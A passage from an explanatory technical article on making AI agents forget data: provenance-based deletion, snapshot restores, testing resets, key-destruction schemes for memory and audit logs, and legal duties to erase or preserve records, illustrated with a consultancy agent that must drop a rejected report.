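Suppose the consultancy's wrapper lacks the rule that holds notes back until the agent has decided what to buy. The agent's week goes like this:

- **Monday:** The agent makes notes on the client's brief. The wrapper saves a snapshot, which is a full copy of the memory store, that night.
- **Tuesday:** The agent reads the three reports, writes one summary of them, buys the 40- and 50-credit reports and rejects the other.
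- **Wednesday:** An analyst adds notes from an interview with a retailer.
- **Thursday:** The agent writes a plan for the client from the brief, the summary and the interview.

On Friday the seller asks whether the rejected report is gone. The consultancy has four options:

| Reset | What still contains the finding | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the report | The summary and the plan | Nothing else |
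| Delete the report and everything derived from it | Nothing in the store | The summary and the plan |
| Restore Monday's snapshot | Nothing in the store | Everything since Monday, including the interview and the bought reports |
| Start empty | Nothing in the store | All of the above and the notes on the brief |

Deleting only the report loses the least work but doesn't meet the seller's condition. Deleting everything derived from the report is usually the best choice if the wrapper has recorded what each item came from. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, does this by recording which earlier messages were in the context when the model wrote each reply. When a user deletes a message, the software follows those links forward and deletes every reply it reaches. Here, deleting the report would also delete the summary derived from it and the plan derived from the summary.

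The links must also cover indirect steps. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model received only the last five messages, so the message in which the user mentioned living in Paris soon dropped out. A later reply still depended on that message, because the last five included an earlier reply that mentioned the city.

The agent can then redo the lost work. It writes a new summary from the two reports it bought and a new plan from that summary, the brief and the interview. This takes two model calls, and neither text has the rejected report among its sources.

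Restoring a snapshot doesn't require provenance, but the consultancy has to know when the problem began. If an attacker planted a false note in March and nobody noticed until June, the consultancy has to go back to a snapshot from before the attack and lose three months of work. Restoring a snapshot can also undo things that should be permanent. If the ledger is in the snapshot, `spent` goes back to zero and the agent can spend another 100 credits. If Monday's snapshot contains a note that another client deleted on Wednesday, the note comes back. The wrapper should therefore keep the ledger and a list of deleted items outside the snapshot, and repeat those deletions after every restore.

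Starting with an empty memory is the simplest option to check and may have little downside for an agent that works on short tasks. The wrapper still needs the ledger, and copies outside the store remain, as with the other three options.

### When provenance is too coarse

In the example, the agent loses what it wrote about the two reports it paid for, because the provenance lists all three reports as sources of the summary. If the agent had written a separate note on each report, the wrapper could have deleted one note and kept the other two. The wrapper would still have to delete the plan if the agent had read all three notes to write it.

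The loss grows quickly with the number of sources behind each note. If a note depends on $f$ sources and users delete each source with probability $p$, the chance that the note survives is

$$(1-p)^f$$

If users delete 1% of sources, a note with 4 sources survives 96% of the time, but one with 100 survives only 37% of the time.

Ameur and colleagues found nearly this pattern when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote memories of ten long conversations. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on about 180 messages on average. Deleting 1% of the messages then removed 73% of the memories, compared with 3.8% when the model wrote facts from four messages at a time. With a smaller model, facts from short windows of messages also led to better answers than session summaries, though a memory that compares several reports can't be based on only four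 messages.

Rewriting the lost memories reversed most of the drop in scores that the deletions caused. With session summaries, the model's answers scored 27.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct wording before any deletion. Deleting 1% of the messages lowered the score to 13.8, and it rose to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from what remained.

The owner could also try to work out which sources actually influenced each note. Ameur and colleagues tested a rule that recorded only the three passages most similar to the note as its sources. This rule deleted far less than the strict rule, which counts everything in the context as a source. But after they used it to delete 71 planted secrets, the remaining session summaries still revealed the topics of 13. Under the strict rule, the remaining summaries revealed none.

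Without provenance, the owner can only search for notes that resemble the deleted item. Ohrimenko tested this kind of search at several levels of strictness. When the search was broad enough to remove the unwanted facts as thoroughly as DeLLM did, the model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100% to 26%.

### Testing a reset

The consultancy can test a reset by comparing the reset agent's answers with those of an agent that has the same memories but never read the rejected report. It asks both agents the same questions many times, such as what Lisbon shoppers look for in chilled meals. The second agent is needed because a model may mention shelf life from its training or by guessing.

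Ohrimenko tested GPT-5 nano with DeLLM on 40 invented facts. It answered 92.5% of the questions correctly before the deletion and 37.5% afterwards. The same model with no memory at all got 35% right, one question fewer, and Ohrimenko found no trace of the answers in the store. Without this baseline, the 37.5% would suggest a serious leak.

If the two agents give the same answers, that is some evidence that the reset worked, but not proof, partly because the match could be due to chance. If each agent answers 100 times and the finding comes up 12 times for one and 11 for the other, the true rates could still differ by nearly ten percentage points.

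The fact may also still be in the store, where the question failed to bring it up. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured this with 456 secrets hidden in long conversations. For each secret, the conversation contained a direct statement and several ordinary records that implied it together, like the notes that gave away the counselling appointment. After deleting the statement and everything derived from it, the researchers asked the same model about the secret in two ways:

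- Through the memory system's own search, as a user would.
- By giving the model all the remaining records that bore on the secret.

With a store that keeps every message word for word, the model gave the right answer for 57% to 60% of secrets when it used the system's own search, down from more than 90%. When it received the relevant records directly, it was right for at least 96%. The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete. In one setup, the search test then recovered only 4% of the secrets, which looks like a successful reset, but the test that supplied records directly still recovered 54%.

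The second test gives the reader more help than a real attacker would have, because the researchers had marked the relevant records in advance. But it shows that the information was still there and could be retrieved with a better search or a luckier question.

It also shows a limit of deleting by provenance. The ordinary records weren't derived from the secret, so tracing links from the secret won't find them. This may not matter for the seller's report, because if the two bought reports together imply the same finding, the consultancy has paid for it. It would matter to a person who wants a diagnosis forgotten, because the remaining records could still imply it.

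The consultancy also can't check backups, logs or the provider's copy by comparing answers, because the agent doesn't use them. To look for leftover copies, the consultancy can plant a unique made-up detail, such as a false product code, delete it, and search every file it controls. This search finds exact copies but misses paraphrases.

### Erasing text from a permanent log

A tamper-evident log makes a reset easier to audit but harder to complete. If the log contains the full text of the rejected report, deleting that record breaks the chain, and keeping it means the consultancy still has the report.

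The usual remedy is to encrypt the text and destroy the key when the text must be deleted. In the system *aiAuthZ* describes, the hash of each record covers a fingerprint of the text and the decision the software made, but not the encrypted text, so the software can erase the encrypted text and still verify the whole chain. An auditor can see, for example, that the agent read a document on Tuesday and that the software erased its text on Friday, but can't read the text.

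Someone can use the fingerprint to check guesses about the original text. For example, a five-digit door code has only 100,000 possible values, and a computer can try them all in under a second. The wrapper can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, and destroying that number together with the key.

Destroying the report's key doesn't affect the summary if the summary has its own key. In the system that Ameur and colleagues built, called Linera, the key to each memory therefore depends on the keys to its sources. In simplified form, the keys in the example would be

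$$k_{\text{summary}} = H(k_{35},\ k_{40},\ k_{50},\ s_1), \qquad k_{\text{plan}} = H(k_{\text{summary}},\ k_{\text{brief}},\ k_{\text{interview}},\ s_2)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are secret values for the summary and the plan. The software doesn't store the keys to derived memories permanently, but computes them when it needs them. Once it destroys the secret behind $k_{35}$, nobody can compute the key to the summary or the plan again. The software doesn't have to find the copies, so this also works for a backup in another building.

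Ameur and colleagues tested Linera against an attacker who steals every file and the current keys after deletion. The attacker recovered 70 of the 71 planted secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each item had an independent key, and none with Linera and the strict rule on sources.

Destroying the keys doesn't protect text that someone copied out beforehand, or the same fact in an unrelated message. The attacker can also see which memories depended on which, how large they were and when the agent wrote them. If an old backup contains the keys, whoever has it can undo the deletion. The seller can't see the keys being destroyed, so it has to trust the consultancy or ask for attested deletion in an enclave.

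### Duties to erase and duties to keep

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, for example when it no longer needs the data or they withdraw the consent it relied on. Exceptions cover data that the organisation needs for legal claims or must keep by law. A report on shoppers in general probably contains no personal data, so only the contract with the seller requires the consultancy to erase it. Notes from the retailer interview might well fall under Article 17.

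Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that buys market reports probably wouldn't. These requirements don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates.

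A log can show that an event took place without keeping the personal data involved, so the duty to keep records and the duty to erase personal data conflict less than they seem to. One good way to do this is to encrypt the data and destroy the key when the data must be erased.

A court can still require a company to keep the text itself. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked the court to stop it from deleting ChatGPT conversations that might serve as evidence. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws might require it. A district judge upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

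The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of OpenAI's models through its developer interface, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores. For everyone else, OpenAI could no longer keep its usual promise to remove deleted conversations within 30 days. If the consultancy had sent the rejected report to OpenAI that summer without a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI might have had to keep a copy, whatever the consultancy had promised the seller.

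OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company still holds some data from April to September 2025, but none from conversations that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In January 2026 the district judge confirmed that OpenAI must give the publishers a sample of 20 million logs with users' identifying details removed (Lee 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

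The dispute continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs, according to *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (Moreno, 2026). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order.

A company that erases data by destroying keys has to plan for such orders, because a destroyed key can't be recovered. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) recommends building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. The consultancy's wrapper would then need one control that immediately stops the agent from using a report or anything derived from it, and a separate one that destroys the keys only after checking that no court order covers the data.
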